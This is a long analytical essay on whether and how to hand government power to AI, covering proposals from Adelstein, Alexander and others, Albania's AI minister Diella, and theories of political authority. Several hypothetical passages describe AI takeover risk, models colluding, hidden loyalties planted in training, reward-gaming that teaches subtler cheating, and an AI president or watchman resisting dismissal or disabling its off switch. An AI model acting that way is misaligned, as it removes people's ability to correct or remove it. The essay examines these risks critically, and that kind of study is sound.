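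If people are likely to take back power for bad reasons, a right of recall could undo the benefits of the handover, which is an argument for making it permanent. Forethought's summary compares a permanent handover to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. However, Ulysses knew what the Sirens would do to him and roughly how long he would be tied up, while people who handed over power for ever would know neither.

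Adelstein's better argument is about what happens without a handover. Over thousands of years, he writes, people will either lock in their values, as if the ancient Egyptians had imposed theirs on everyone since, or let them drift. Drifting values may not improve, because the values that spread most efficiently will be the ones that last. So a critic can't assume that keeping people in charge would preserve what they care about today. But it would let people debate each change as it came, which has some value even if they sometimes argue badly.

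Adelstein also worries that a company or government might build the ruling AI to serve the builder's own interests. His remedies include an international project, or requiring leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to agree on a plan. Agreement would be reassuring only if the models reached it independently, and models may collude even when they are meant to work alone, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were. Adelstein proposes having people and other AIs watch for collusion.

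### Should people keep a veto?

Under a more cautious arrangement, an AI would propose decisions and people could reject them. Adelstein compares this to letting an amateur veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. If the AI's judgement is better than ours, we will usually be wrong when we disagree with it.

A human veto over an AI's proposals can be worth having even if most vetoes are mistaken. Suppose 5% of the proposals are bad, and people veto 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, they would block 40 bad ones and 190 good ones, so more than four in five vetoes would be mistaken. The veto would still do more good than harm if a bad proposal would do more than 4.75 times (190/40) as much harm as a good one would do good.

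If b is the share of proposals that are bad, s the share of bad ones the veto stops and f the share of good ones it wrongly stops, the veto pays when

cost of a bad act / gain from a good act > (1 − b)f / (bs)

As the AI improves, the veto becomes harder to justify.

| Share of proposals that are bad | Good ones stopped per 1,000 | Bad ones stopped per 1,000 | A bad act must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
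| 5% | 190 | 40 | 4.75 times a good one's gain |
| 1% | 198 | 8 | 24.75 times |
| 0.1% | 199.8 | 0.8 | about 250 times |

A bad move loses Carlsen at most one game, but some bad government decisions could kill millions of people or make later correction impossible. For those decisions, even 250 times may be a low threshold. For routine decisions, a veto could easily do more harm than good. People could therefore keep a veto only for acts that are both dangerous and hard to reverse, and leave routine decisions, such as bus schedules, to the AI.

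Adelstein argues that people will be most inclined to reject the reforms they most need, because they have already made the ones they find easy. This weakens the case for the veto. For example, people would probably ignore an AI's proposal for drastic action to help wild animals. Suppose the good proposals that people wrongly stop are ten times as valuable as ordinary good ones. If 5% of proposals are bad, the veto is then worthwhile only if a bad proposal would do at least 47.5 times as much harm as an ordinary good one would do good. In an emergency, delay would raise that figure further.

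Adelstein's chess comparison leaves out the main reason for a veto, which is that the AI might not want what people want. The amateur and Carlsen both want to win, and both know what winning is. Someone who suspected that Carlsen had bet on his opponent would want a veto, even if they couldn't match him at chess. Adelstein's first condition would remove that suspicion by requiring strong evidence of alignment. So the comparison applies to an AI that people already have good reason to trust, and how much trust they need depends on how much damage it could do.

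### Deferring on risk but not on values

People could also hand over only some kinds of decisions. Redwood Research describes AIs that would manage the dangers of advanced AI while people kept the long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources of space. The AIs would still accept correction from some group of people or from an institution that people ultimately run.

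Redwood Research would defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable ones would be harder to align. Even AIs no smarter than the best human experts might work more than 30 times as fast. Redwood hopes that AIs that start out aligned and wise enough would make their successors more so. It thinks that, given a good start, the AIs' chance of managing the risks successfully is probably above 90%, with only about a month's lead over outside threats. It says that deferring in a rush would still pose huge risks, and that buying more time for safety work would be much better.

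This plan asks much less of the AI than Adelstein's does. The AI would not have to solve population ethics, and people could take decades over questions that Adelstein wants AIs to answer. The plan also resembles Yudkowsky's later advice to use the first advanced AI for a limited task and leave the larger question for later. Adelstein would worry that people would never hand over control, because he thinks efforts to prevent a handover in the short term make it less likely to happen at all. He also thinks people left to decide about the galaxies would not take much interest in moral advice.

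Managing risk would also involve decisions about values. Redwood Research mentions that the AIs might buy time by coordinating with foreign adversaries or sabotaging them. Whether to sabotage another country is a moral and political decision even when the danger is urgent, and an AI working 30 times as fast as a person might make that decision before anyone noticed it needed to be made.

People's control over values would not be secure either. Under full deference, as Redwood defines it, people would be in trouble if the AI turned out to be seriously misaligned, so they would keep the big decisions only because the AI let them. Even if the AI let them, they would still have to settle which people it should obey. Redwood's example is part of the US government, which most of the world's people have no vote in choosing.

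## Five ways to give AI a part in government

An AI that obeys a government is only as safe as the people who run the government. This worries Alexander, so he would sometimes prefer an AI that could refuse their orders. His October essay sets out five proposals, ranging from AI soldiers who won't help with a coup to a godlike AI that arranges the world as it likes. He argues that governing is a service, and that machines may as well provide it if they do it better. He also argues that AI will make human rulers far more dangerous, because a tyrant with obedient machines doesn't need anyone else's cooperation.

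### The state as a service provider

Alexander thinks handing government over to AI seems strange mostly to people who see the state as the highest expression of a nation's life and want one of their own at the top. He prefers the liberal view that the state exists to help people pursue their own goals. On that view, robot legislators are no stranger than robot rubbish collectors if they do the job better. He argues that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama in 2008 can't have cared much about having a president who looked like them, and asks why they should insist on a human one.

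The comparison with rubbish collection works for much of what governments do. Few residents care whether a person or a program renews their driving licence. But a town decides what the job is before it hires a rubbish company, and it can see whether the bins are empty. A legislature decides what the jobs are, who pays for them and who goes to prison for refusing. A town can also sack its rubbish company, but it might not be able to remove an AI that commanded the police.

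Amodei makes a broader objection. He says advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but would not trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency even if it were true, and he thinks the argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. Williams doubts that Amodei is as opposed to handover as he claims, but that does not weaken the argument. The historian Jill Lepore makes a related complaint in an interview with Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*. She connects Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for automated government to the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century, and says companies should not manage AI without public oversight.

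Alexander could reply that voters might choose an AI and later dismiss it, which they can't do with an autocrat. His first three proposals all keep some kind of voting, so Amodei's comparison fits them less well than the last two.

### An army loyal to democracy

Alexander calls his mildest proposal "Kemalist AI". Elected politicians would still make the laws and command the army, but its AI soldiers would be loyal to democracy itself and would not help anyone overthrow it.

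Today, a president who wants to become a dictator needs workers to keep the economy going and soldiers to control the streets. Enough of them believe in democracy that they could stop him by refusing to cooperate. AI may replace both groups. Ball, a critic of handover, also warns that people could lose political power once companies no longer need their labour. Alexander adds that with advanced enough technology a dictator could control everyone's minds and never lose power. In his post on Plan A, he named two likely results of a poorly controlled intelligence explosion, the end of the world and "permanent techno-oligarchy".

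Even a small risk of a coup matters a great deal if the coup could be permanent. Greece lost its democracy to a group of colonels in 1967 and had it back by 1974, but nobody would get it back from Alexander's dictator. If the chance of a successful coup were 1% in each four-year presidential term, the chance of democracy lasting a hundred terms would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

He finds some other safeguards weak. Giving everybody an equally good AI for economic work wouldn't help, because the army would still take orders from someone. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve military orders, they could agree to rule together. Requiring 51% of voters to approve every order with their own cryptographic keys would prevent that, but he doesn't expect anyone to set it up.

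The name recalls Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, whose army long saw itself as the guardian of his secular republic. In 1960 the army overthrew an elected government, and the new regime hanged the prime minister, Adnan Menderes, the next year. The generals took power again in 1980. Soldiers loyal to democracy have to decide when it is in danger, which is sometimes hard. A president who postpones an election for a month after an earthquake might be protecting voters or taking away their vote.

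It might be safer to build AI soldiers that can refuse orders but never act without them. They would refuse to fire on parliament, but they would not arrest the president on their own initiative. This would stop most coups, since a coup needs soldiers to act. It would not remove a president who lost an election and refused to leave office, so somebody else would need the power to do that.

AI soldiers might also fail together. Suppose a coup needs twenty garrison commanders, each with a 70% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. Twenty copies of one model would probably all make the same choice. Even if the model is 99% likely to refuse, the chance that all twenty copies obey is then 1%, about twelve times as high. Human commanders watch each other, so the real gap would be smaller. Using several models from different developers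 would narrow it further, unless the models had the same flaw or learned to work together.

Voters could remove the politicians at an election, but removing the army is harder. If officials can retrain the soldiers, a would-be tyrant will do so before the coup, but if retraining is impossible, nobody can correct a mistake in the soldiers' understanding of democracy.

### Who trains the loyal soldiers?

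Alexander's case depends on the claim that obedient machines controlled by a tyrant are a worse risk than machines with their own values. Tom Davidson compares the two dangers in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. Like Adelstein, he thinks that current models are nicer than most people and that developers can make AIs better than evolution made us. He adds that a person who seized control of the world would probably be worse than average. But an AI takeover would show that the AI's training had failed badly, so the good behavior of today's models is little evidence of how that AI would rule.

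That last point weakens the case for the AI soldiers. An army that works as designed is obviously better than a tyrant, but the fair comparison is between a tyrant and an army whose training has failed. The army is worth having if

(fall in the chance of human takeover) × (harm from human takeover) > (rise in the chance of AI takeover) × (harm from AI takeover)

Only the increase in the risk of an AI takeover counts against loyal soldiers, because soldiers trained purely to obey might also turn on people. Suppose loyal soldiers cut the chance of a human takeover from 10% to 2% but raise the chance of an AI takeover from 5% to 10%. The trade is worthwhile as long as an AI takeover is less than 1.6 times as bad as a human one.

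The real risks may be much larger. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He says current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that punishing them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. An AI soldier trained this way might defend democracy in every exercise but act differently in a real crisis.

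Whoever trains the AI soldiers could also secretly make them loyal to himself. Human soldiers learn to believe in democracy from parents, teachers and friends whom no president controls, whereas AI soldiers might all get that belief from one company in one month. A legislature could let rival parties inspect the training and run their own tests, but they might miss a well-hidden loyalty.

American officials have already fought with an AI company over a smaller version of this problem. Anthropic wouldn't accept a Defense Department contract unless the department promised not to use its models for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance, according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, complained of depending on a provider that wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation." The Pentagon labelled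 Anthropic a supply chain threat, and Anthropic sued. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that Anthropic was right to raise the alarm and that developers should train models to respect liberty. Such training would restrain officials, but Michael's complaint would also apply to whoever trained Alexander's soldiers, since voters wouldn't have chosen the trainers.

Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, goes further. He worries less about rogue AI killing everyone than about a handful of companies using very powerful AI to weaken the public. He told Shapira, in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, that he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with "their creators' goals". Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a similar worry in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to a different essay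 by Alexander. That essay supports letting careful companies build dangerous AI first so they have time to make it safe. Buterin equates this with openly domineering plans, in which a small group decides that it is the good guys and must get there before the bad guys.

These objections don't make an obedient army a better choice, because whoever trains it could hide a loyalty in it too. But they do mean that Alexander's proposal protects people much better from a bad president than from a bad developer.

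### Electing an AI president

Even if the loyal army existed, Alexander points out, it might be guarding corrupt politicians who win elections with AI-made propaganda. It would then be tempting to let the honest AIs govern directly. In America, the smallest change that would allow this is a constitutional amendment letting an AI run for president. Alexander imagines a 2028 election between four human politicians and Claude 10, a perfectly aligned AI that can't lie, wants nothing for itself, knows when to ask for advice, and has policies closer to yours than its opponents' are. He asks whether you would vote for it.

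He expects readers to protest that Claude 10 must have some hidden flaw, and he thinks this is too cynical. He compares Claude 10 with the politicians America has. He believes that fifty more years of decline at the current rate would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or some form of annihilation. Someone who shares that view should accept a fair amount of risk to get a better president.

Without Alexander's assurance that the candidate was perfect, though, voters would have to rely on its answers to questions and the results of tests, many of them run by the company that made it. Human candidates fool people as well, but voters can examine decades of their past behaviour, which no company designed, and can usually hear from former colleagues who dislike them.

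An office-holder also has to be removable and answerable. Formally, Claude 10 would be both, since Congress could impeach it and voters could reject it after four years. It could explain its decisions patiently to every citizen who asked, which no human president can do, although the reasons it gave might not be its real ones. Penalties would be a less reliable check on an AI than on human presidents, who behave better partly because they fear defeat, disgrace and prison. An AI that wanted nothing for itself would not care about these penalties, and would not need them to behave well. But if it had only seemed to want nothing, it might care very much about dismissal, which would give it a reason to interfere with the next election, and soldiers that were copies of the same model might not stop it.

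The maker could also change the president by updating it, so Congress would probably have to freeze the model for the whole term. One online commenter proposes an AI guardian with a fixed term, after which people could choose another model or end the arrangement. A participant in the same discussion sees a frozen mind as an advantage, because power could not gradually corrupt it. But a frozen president would know about new events only from its briefings. The American constitution also bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, so a judge might have to decide whether Claude 11 is the same person as Claude 10.

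The commenter had asked Claude Sonnet 3.6, an old model, how it would feel about the guardian's job. It said it would hesitate to take power, would want extensive checks, and would work to make itself unnecessary, which are promises human candidates often make too.

### A parliament of personal representatives

In the third proposal, the "Parliament of Angels", each citizen has an AI that votes on laws as she would if she were smarter, better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours negotiating. She could train it by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire, or naming her favourite pundit and the few points where they disagree. She could overrule it on any issue and vote herself.

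Alexander worries that elected representatives may be corrupt or out of touch, but that voters who decide everything directly don't have time to read the laws. He gives the example of a Californian ballot measure called the End Homelessness Act that spends one cent on homelessness and, at the bottom, $10 billion on an interest group. A personal AI would read the whole measure for the voter.

This keeps more power with ordinary people than an AI president does, and each citizen can dismiss her own representative without asking anyone. It resembles Yudkowsky's plan to extrapolate everyone's wishes, but it uses bargaining instead of a single prediction and adds an override. The override is of limited use, because if your AI votes against your opinion, it may have misunderstood you, or it may have learned something that would have changed your mind. You might have to study the law to find out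 which, and the AI was meant to save you that work.

A small bias could therefore go unnoticed. Suppose 60% of citizens use representatives from the same company, and a flaw switches one in twenty of those representatives from no to yes. That moves 3% of all votes, enough to pass a law 52 to 48 that would have failed 49 to 51. In *AI*, a newsletter post on handover, the technology writer Parekh (2026) would like billions of AIs to work for eight billion people, and he devotes one of his three instalments to who owns the agents. In a parliament like this one, the owner of a popular model could become the most powerful person in the country without holding office.

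Amodei has suggested a more modest arrangement, in which AI helps citizens find common ground and people still make the decisions. A law like the one-cent homelessness act could still pass when people were too busy to read its summary, but they would know who had voted for it. Under either arrangement, a parliament needs someone to carry out its laws, which again raises the question of whom the soldiers obey.

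### The night watchman and the nanny

The fourth proposal, an AI night watchman, shares its name with the "night-watchman state", a government that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves the rest to them. The AI would have the force needed to prevent attacks, so it could interfere in everything else whenever it chose, as Britain could in the princely states of India. People could remove the watchman only if it had an off switch that it would not defend, and anyone planning an attack would try to reach that switch before attacking.

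The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed a guardian of this sort in 2012, in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* His "Nanny AI" would be only somewhat more intelligent than people. It would have worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, and would prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its mission. Goertzel wanted to give people time to study superintelligence before anyone built it.

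The nanny would do far more than a watchman. Goertzel wanted it to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food and housing, so it would be deeply involved in medicine and the economy. But it would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, from quickly making itself more intelligent, and from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI.

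A deadline is an attractive safeguard because it doesn't depend on the nanny's assessment of its own performance. But nobody who agreed to a 200-year arrangement would be likely to see it end, and control would then go to another AI. The rule about majorities would also allow the nanny to mistreat 5% of the population if the other 95% approved or didn't mind.

In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026), a technologist, investor and science fiction writer, rejects the idea of a single global coordinator. He considers concentrated power the greatest risk and wants many competing AIs that people use to check one another. He says he would change his mind if he believed that one AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

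The case for a watchman depends largely on whether other AIs could stop one that tried to kill everyone. Suppose there are a hundred AI projects, each with a 0.1% chance per year of producing an AI that tries. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If nothing could stop an attempt, people would need a watchman or fewer projects. If the other AIs stopped 99 attempts in every 100, the yearly chance of disaster would be about 0.1%. A watchman might be less likely than that to go wrong, but if it did, there would be no comparable AI to stop it.

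### A godlike AI

Alexander's strongest proposal is called "God". In the passage Teslo quotes, he supposes that people have built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned. He would then prefer to let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity, and asks why people shouldn't just tell it to arrange the world as it sees fit. The AI would decide everything, including how much to leave to people, and nobody could remove it unless it agreed.

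Teslo takes this to be the proposal Alexander favours. She doubts anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, and asks at what point most of humanity would consent. Alexander doesn't specify whom "our" includes. If he means one company's safety staff, billions of people would get a new ruler because a few hundred engineers were satisfied that it was benevolent. A worldwide vote would be fairer, although most voters would be relying on the same engineers' judgment, and people born later would have had no vote.

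The service-provider argument is weakest here. A town that doesn't like its rubbish collectors can try others for a year, but people would have to be right about a godlike AI the first time, even though it would be too complicated for them to check.

Mowshowitz responds to proposals like these by saying that people shouldn't build the AI. He knows of no other plan that avoids handing over control without being at least as bad, and he thinks other ways of keeping people in charge would either involve something worse or not last. If he is right that they wouldn't last, Alexander's milder proposals may not stay mild. Each leaves people in charge of machines that do the work better than they do, and every failure by a human official would be another reason to give the machines more of it. Alexander himself gives them more when he moves from the loyal army to the AI president.

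### Albania's AI minister

Albania has come closest to giving an AI one of these roles. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI called Diella would join his cabinet and take charge of public procurement. He said it would make government tenders completely free of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. Albania's national information agency, AKSHI, built it with help from Microsoft.

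Diella's legal powers are much smaller than its title suggests. The Albanian constitution requires ministers to be adult citizens, and Diella is neither an adult nor a citizen. President Bajram Begaj's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister, so he answers for whatever it does and can switch it off. Rama said that decisions about tenders would pass from the ministries to Diella in stages, which makes it more like a procurement program with an avatar than a member of the government.

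On 18 September Diella appeared on screens in parliament, as a woman in traditional dress, and gave a short speech saying it had not come to replace people. Opposition members banged on their desks and threw water bottles. They called the appointment unconstitutional and said it would hide corruption rather than end it. In October, Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning an AI assistant for each of his party's 83 members of parliament. The assistants would follow debates and tell members what they had missed. This was a small step towards a parliament of AI helpers, though only one party would have them.

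That December, anti-corruption prosecutors had AKSHI's director and her deputy placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging the agency's own tenders. The case involved the agency that built and maintained Diella, though it did not depend on anything Diella had decided. Even if an AI can't be bribed, it can still favour a bidder if the people who set its criteria have taken bribes. Prosecutors can't put Diella on trial, so they would have to look for those people.

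## Does better judgement give a right to rule?

Diella's troubles came mostly from the people around it. If an AI had honest makers, meant well and made better decisions than any government, most practical objections to putting it in charge would disappear, but it might still have no right to rule.

### Plato's case for rule by those who know

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm. None of them has learned to navigate, and they call the one man who studies the stars and winds a useless stargazer. Plato thinks philosophers should be kings for the same reason that the navigator should steer. His argument runs roughly as follows:

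1. Governing well requires knowledge of what is good for a city.
2. Only a few people have this knowledge, and most could never acquire it.
3. Whoever has the knowledge that a task requires should be in charge of it.
4. Therefore, the few who know what is good for a city should rule it.

Plato also thought that cities do best when their rulers are least eager for power. An AI that had never sought control would meet that condition too.

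The political scientist Robert Dahl replied to arguments like this by denying that any group of people has enough knowledge and virtue to govern the rest. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a superintelligence might have the knowledge Dahl thought no human could have. Since we have also assumed that the AI has good intentions, anyone who opposes putting it in charge has to argue against premise 3.

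The ship analogy supports that premise less than Plato thought. A navigator knows how to reach Egypt, but the passengers decide whether to go. The philosopher David Estlund goes further in his 2008 book *Democratic Authority*, where he replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that your diet is killing you without having the right to control what you eat.

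### Rule that every reasonable person could accept

Estlund assumes that nobody has authority over anyone else until someone justifies it. The justification must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Crazy and vicious views don't qualify, so a fanatic can't veto a government. But a reasonable objection counts even if it is mistaken.

For example, someone might propose giving university graduates extra votes because they know more. Estlund thinks this proposal fails because a reasonable person could suspect that graduates share biases nobody has yet identified. He still thinks results matter. In his view, democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than a coin toss would, and partly because qualified people can accept it.

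Suppose that in a severe drought the waterworks AI limits each resident to 80 litres a day, halves the farms' supply and fines anyone who takes more. Nobody gave it the power to do this, but its plan is in fact the best way to share the water. A grower could accept all its forecasts and still reasonably doubt that it has divided the water rightly between crops and gardens. On Estlund's view, "the AI knows best" would then not justify these rules.

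Putting an AI that outperforms everyone in charge would not rank some citizens above others, as giving graduates extra votes does. If the AI's record became as good as a calculator's, it might also become unreasonable to doubt its forecasts. But reasonable people would probably still disagree about crops and gardens, because they disagree partly about what matters.

Estlund's test also depends heavily on who counts as qualified. His requirement must itself be acceptable to all qualified points of view, but a Platonist would reject it, so Estlund has to treat the Platonist view as unqualified. A supporter of AI rule could fairly complain that this decides the matter in advance.

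He does allow for authority that people never agreed to. After a plane crash, a flight attendant helping the injured may order an unhurt passenger to assist her. The passenger can't escape her authority by refusing to recognise it, because refusing would be wrong. A town about to run out of drinking water might have to obey the AI for similar reasons, but only while the emergency lasted.

### Raz and authority as a service

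The strongest support for AI authority comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority, which he set out most fully in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On this view, a directive normally binds you if you would better act on the reasons you already have by following it than by deciding for yourself.

The residents already have reasons to use less water, since they don't want the hospital to run dry or their neighbours to go thirsty. But none of them knows how much is left or what everyone else is using. Suppose a resident uses a fair amount on 60 days out of 100 when she relies on her own judgement, and would do so on 90 if she followed the AI's order. She would act on her own reasons better by obeying, so the order binds her, even though she never voted for the AI and can't understand its calculations.

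Raz thinks a binding order should replace her own judgement on the matter instead of being one more thing to weigh. If she obeyed only when she agreed with the AI, she would still be doing what she thought best, and would be back to 60 days out of 100.

Raz's account gives an AI less authority than Plato's argument would, because it makes authority vary with the person and the subject. Raz suggests that someone who has lived beside a river all his life may not be subject to the government's authority over its conservation. A retired hydrologist might know more than the AI about her own well, though she would still have reason to follow a common schedule for the reservoir. An AI's skill at rationing water would give it no authority over schools.

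Raz later added that an authority can bind people only on matters where deciding well is more important than deciding for oneself. An AI might choose better spouses for the residents than they would choose for themselves, but it would have no authority to do so. The same is true of religion, and probably of careers.

When people share a reservoir, the result mostly matters more than who decides. A vaccination order is harder to classify, because it concerns both other people's safety and what goes into a person's own body. Measles spreads easily, so the justification for a measles order is similar to that for an order on sharing water. Tetanus doesn't pass from person to person, so the case for letting adults decide for themselves is much stronger, even if the AI would decide better.

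Some philosophers doubt that Raz has explained authority at all. Stephen Darwall objects that you may have every reason to do as a brilliant financial adviser tells you, yet you don't wrong her by ignoring her. Raz's account is more convincing for the water order than for investment advice because the resident owes her neighbours a fair share. But she owes it to her neighbours rather than to the AI, so it doesn't obviously follow that the AI may fine her.

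Residents also need a way to tell whether the AI meets Raz's condition. Rost thinks this becomes very hard when an AI is far more capable than people. Residents would have to compare what happened under its orders with what would have happened otherwise, and the AI might change so many things that nobody could. It could also predict and influence the measures they used to judge it. Residents of one town could compare their reservoir with those of similar towns that have no AI, but people under a single AI that ran the world would have nothing to compare it with.

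### A kind master with an off switch

Philip Pettit objects to unchecked power even if nobody ever misuses it. He argues that a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because nothing would stop the master from interfering if he changed his mind. For Pettit, freedom is non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in your life unless you control that power. Showing that an AI is benevolent doesn't answer this objection, because the master in Pettit's example is benevolent too.

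He thinks a state can coerce its citizens without dominating them if they share control over it equally and that control doesn't depend on the state's goodwill. An AI that people could switch off might therefore not dominate them, depending on how the switch worked.

If only the mayor could use the off switch, residents would be exchanging one master for another. If the AI could disable the switch but chose not to, they would be relying on its goodwill, as the slave relies on the master's. And if nobody remembered how to run the pumps by hand, switching off the AI would also switch off the water, so residents couldn't credibly threaten to do it.

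The council could avoid these problems with the waterworks AI by putting the switch beyond the AI's reach, letting residents force a vote on using the switch, and keeping a trained crew at the manual valves. Residents would also need a way to appeal particular decisions, because removing the whole system would do little to help someone who only wants a larger ration for a sick child.

A superintelligence running most of public life would be much less likely to pass. As Rost points out, a formal right to override it would be worth little if people couldn't do so in practice. He compares such an AI with Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC. Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately gave up power. But Roman dictators had a six-month limit, lived among people who expected them to step down, and could suffer if they didn't. An AI that far outperformed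 everyone might have only its own character to restrain it.

Pettit's standard may be too strict. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, thinks that eliminating every possibility of domination is neither possible nor desirable, and prefers to reduce the risk of wrongful interference. On that view, an AI's ability to disable its switch matters less if it is very unlikely to do so. Since we have assumed that the AI means well, this would remove much of Pettit's objection, though Lazar has other reasons to oppose the AI's rule.

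### Lazar's tests for power

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar asks three questions about anyone who holds power over others: what they use it for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to have it. He argues that they need justified aims and must follow proper procedures, such as treating similar cases alike, giving reasons, hearing appeals and removing officials who misbehave. They also need authority, which he thinks governments must get from the governed through democratic procedures.

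Lazar gives the example of phone apps that traced people's contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic. To work well on most phones, the apps needed a system that Google and Apple had designed. The companies chose a version that protected privacy but couldn't support the tracing that health workers did by hand. He thinks the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries, whether or not the companies struck the right balance.

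Lazar thinks the Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, often makes reasonable rulings and has impeccable procedures. But he thinks it lacks the authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally. A drought order from an AI that had given itself the job would lack authority for the same reason, even if every household got its fair share of water and could appeal.

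Lazar (2022) also defends a publicity requirement in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. Those who govern therefore have a duty to explain their decisions to the whole community. The grower needs to know why his farm lost half its water, and other residents need to know enough to judge whether the AI kept to its mandate.

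He allows that unaccountable power might sometimes be justified in a grave emergency. Outside such emergencies, he argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, AI companies that work on aligning their models with human values mostly address only the question of aims. He also asks what democratic authority the companies have to attempt this. The most powerful systems may be too hard to understand to meet the publicity requirement, and he thinks this is a reason to question seriously whether to build them.

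Lazar's tests don't rule out AI government in principle. A town could vote to give its AI the authority to ration water, and the AI could explain its decisions well enough for residents to check them. But the AI could not gain that authority just by making good decisions.

Passing his tests might not make people accept the AI either. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" to mean the belief among the governed that power over them is rightful, and argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. Where an AI can't explain each decision, Abiri suggests that it could operate under published principles, send people short, plain-language letters about important decisions, and give them a second hearing. These measures would also partly meet Lazar's requirement. However, people can wrongly believe that a ruler's power is rightful, so their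 acceptance wouldn't prove that the AI had a right to rule.

### Rulers whose reasoning nobody can follow

Rost, who runs an organisation that studies how people could govern AI far more capable than themselves, combines several of these concerns into six conditions for giving an AI a part in government. He applies each condition first to an existing institution and then to a superintelligence with a limited job, such as monitoring treaties. People would keep control of everything else, could override or dissolve the arrangement, and would have to renew it periodically. He also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job.

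| Rost's condition | Existing example | Problem with a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | US judges may consult COMPAS, a secret program that predicts reoffending, but it can't decide a sentence | People might be unable to understand its reasons |
| Accountability | Central bankers testify to legislators, and politicians can replace them | Overseers couldn't judge its explanations, and penalties might not work |
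| Correction and reversal | Roman dictators had a six-month limit | It would have to accept limits it could escape |
| Non-domination | Governments, courts and a parliament check the European Commission | The gap in ability gives it unchecked power |
| Power at the lowest level that can do the job | National parliaments can object to proposed EU laws, as twelve did in 2012 | Its better performance would tempt people to give it more to do |
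| Resilience | Regulators added new safeguards after the 2008 financial crisis | Everything would depend on one system |

Rost thinks technical progress might solve the problems with accountability and correction. Better institutions might deal with the problems in the last two rows of the table, for example by having several AIs check one another or an independent body enforce the limits of an AI's job. He thinks legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory, because existing theories assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. In Pettit's theory, citizens have to be able to recognise arbitrary interference, and in Raz's they have to be able to judge a ruler's record.

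When rulers and ruled have similar minds, one check can work when another fails. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and politicians can still replace him. With a superintelligence, Rost expects these checks to fail together, because they all depend on people being able to judge what it does.

He considers the objection that his result is circular, because he took his conditions from democratic theory and an AI that nobody can understand was always likely to fail them. He replies that the conditions give mixed results for existing institutions, and that the failures reveal unstated assumptions in the theories. The mixed results show that his conditions don't exclude every kind of expert rule, but not that they are the right conditions for judging a superintelligence. Someone who cares only about outcomes could still reject them.

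Rost may also overestimate how much of a superintelligence's reasoning people would need to follow. He argues that it would lose its advantage if it could reason only in ways people understand. But a decision can be hard to find but easy to check. The waterworks AI might search billions of valve settings in a way no engineer could follow, but an engineer could still confirm that the hospital had enough water and that no household got less than its share. Such checks wouldn't work for decisions whose effects take fifty years to appear, or where people disagree about what to check. Rost suggests that an AI's role may have to be limited to matters where people can judge the results.

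### Could people know or obey its laws?

Governments already use AI to write law. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a water-meter law written by ChatGPT, and the United Arab Emirates has said it plans to use AI to draft laws nationally. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes four ways superhuman lawmakers could undermine the rule of law.

AIs might change laws so quickly that people didn't know what the law was. People might be unable to understand their legal reasoning. They might demand something beyond human ability, such as taking precautions against an enormous number of risks. Or they might adjust the rules continuously, so that there were no longer general, public rules. For example, if the waterworks AI gave each household a new limit every ten minutes, the limit could drop during a resident's shower and make it illegal to finish. Kolt thinks that rules which adapted in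 real time would be arbitrary power, which the rule of law is supposed to prevent.

A council could avoid these problems by requiring the AI to write laws that residents can read, and to change them only on fixed dates. This would waste some water, but people could plan their lives. An AI might write clearer and more consistent laws than human legislators do. Residents could also ask their own AIs what the law required, though they would be relying on one system they couldn't check to interpret another.

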